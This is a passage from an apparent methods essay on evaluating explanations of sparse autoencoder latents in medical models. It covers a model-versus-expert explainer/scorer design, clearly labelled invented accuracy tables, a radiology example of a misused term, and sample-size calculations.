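| Model | Model | The usual automated score, as a baseline |
| Model | Expert | Whether the model's explanation works for someone who knows the field |
| Expert | Model | Whether the model can apply an explanation by someone who knows the field |
| Expert | Expert | How well a short explanation can do without the model's help |

In medicine, Bouchacourt and Brison have filled the first two rows, but the second only for high-scoring latents. One reason to fill the remaining rows is that Parkhamchuk and Payne couldn't tell bad explanations from bad scoring in their study.

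These invented accuracies show how the four results might look under different faults:

| What is wrong | Model–model | Model–expert | Expert–model | Expert–expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's explanation | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Model's scoring | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Both | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Model misuses a term in both roles | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The latent, or the experts' knowledge | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

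An automated score can't reveal a misused term if the scorer misunderstands it in the same way. Suppose a latent fires on reports of any white patch in the lungs, and the explaining model calls this "consolidation". To a radiologist, consolidation means that something such as fluid or pus has filled the air spaces, which is only one cause of a white patch. A scorer that makes the same mistake accepts every white patch, so the explanation scores very well, but a radiologist who takes the word literally would reject many of the reports on which the latent fires.

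If all four results are low, the latent may be incoherent, or it may represent something that the experts don't recognise either. The known concepts can't rule out the second possibility, because they are by definition concepts that experts recognise. Such latents are worth keeping for further tests, especially if the aim is to discover something new.

The protocol tests only claims about when a latent fires. The supplement to *Beyond Top Activations* leaves rigorous evaluation of output-based explanations to future work. In radiology, an expert could at least do a blind comparison of reports written with and without the latent.

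### How many latents to test

Suppose an explanation passes if the expert classifies at least 16 of the 20 passages correctly, which guessing would achieve less than one time in 100. If 80 of the model's 100 explanations pass, the 95 per cent interval for the whole autoencoder is roughly

$$0.80 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{100}} = 0.80 \pm 0.08$$

or 72 to 88 per cent. Halving the margin would take 400 latents. The sample size here is the number of latents, so having the expert read 40 passages for each instead of 20 would make the individual results more reliable but would do little to narrow this interval.

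Comparing explainers on the same latents is more efficient than using separate samples, and the gain is larger when the explainers disagree on fewer latents. Suppose that, for 100 latents, 80 of the experts' explanations pass and 70 of the model's. If 15 latents pass only with the experts' explanation and 5 only with the model's, the difference is 10 points, with a margin of error of 9. If those counts are 30 and 20, the difference is still 10 points but the margin is 14, so the model might be as good as the experts.

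A sample of 100 is also too small to draw conclusions about one part of the field. If 20 of the latents concern rare diseases and 16 of their explanations pass, the interval for their pass rate runs from about 58 to 92 per cent. Researchers who care most about rare diseases would need to sample a larger share of those latents than of the others, then give each one less weight when estimating the pass rate for the whole autoencoder.
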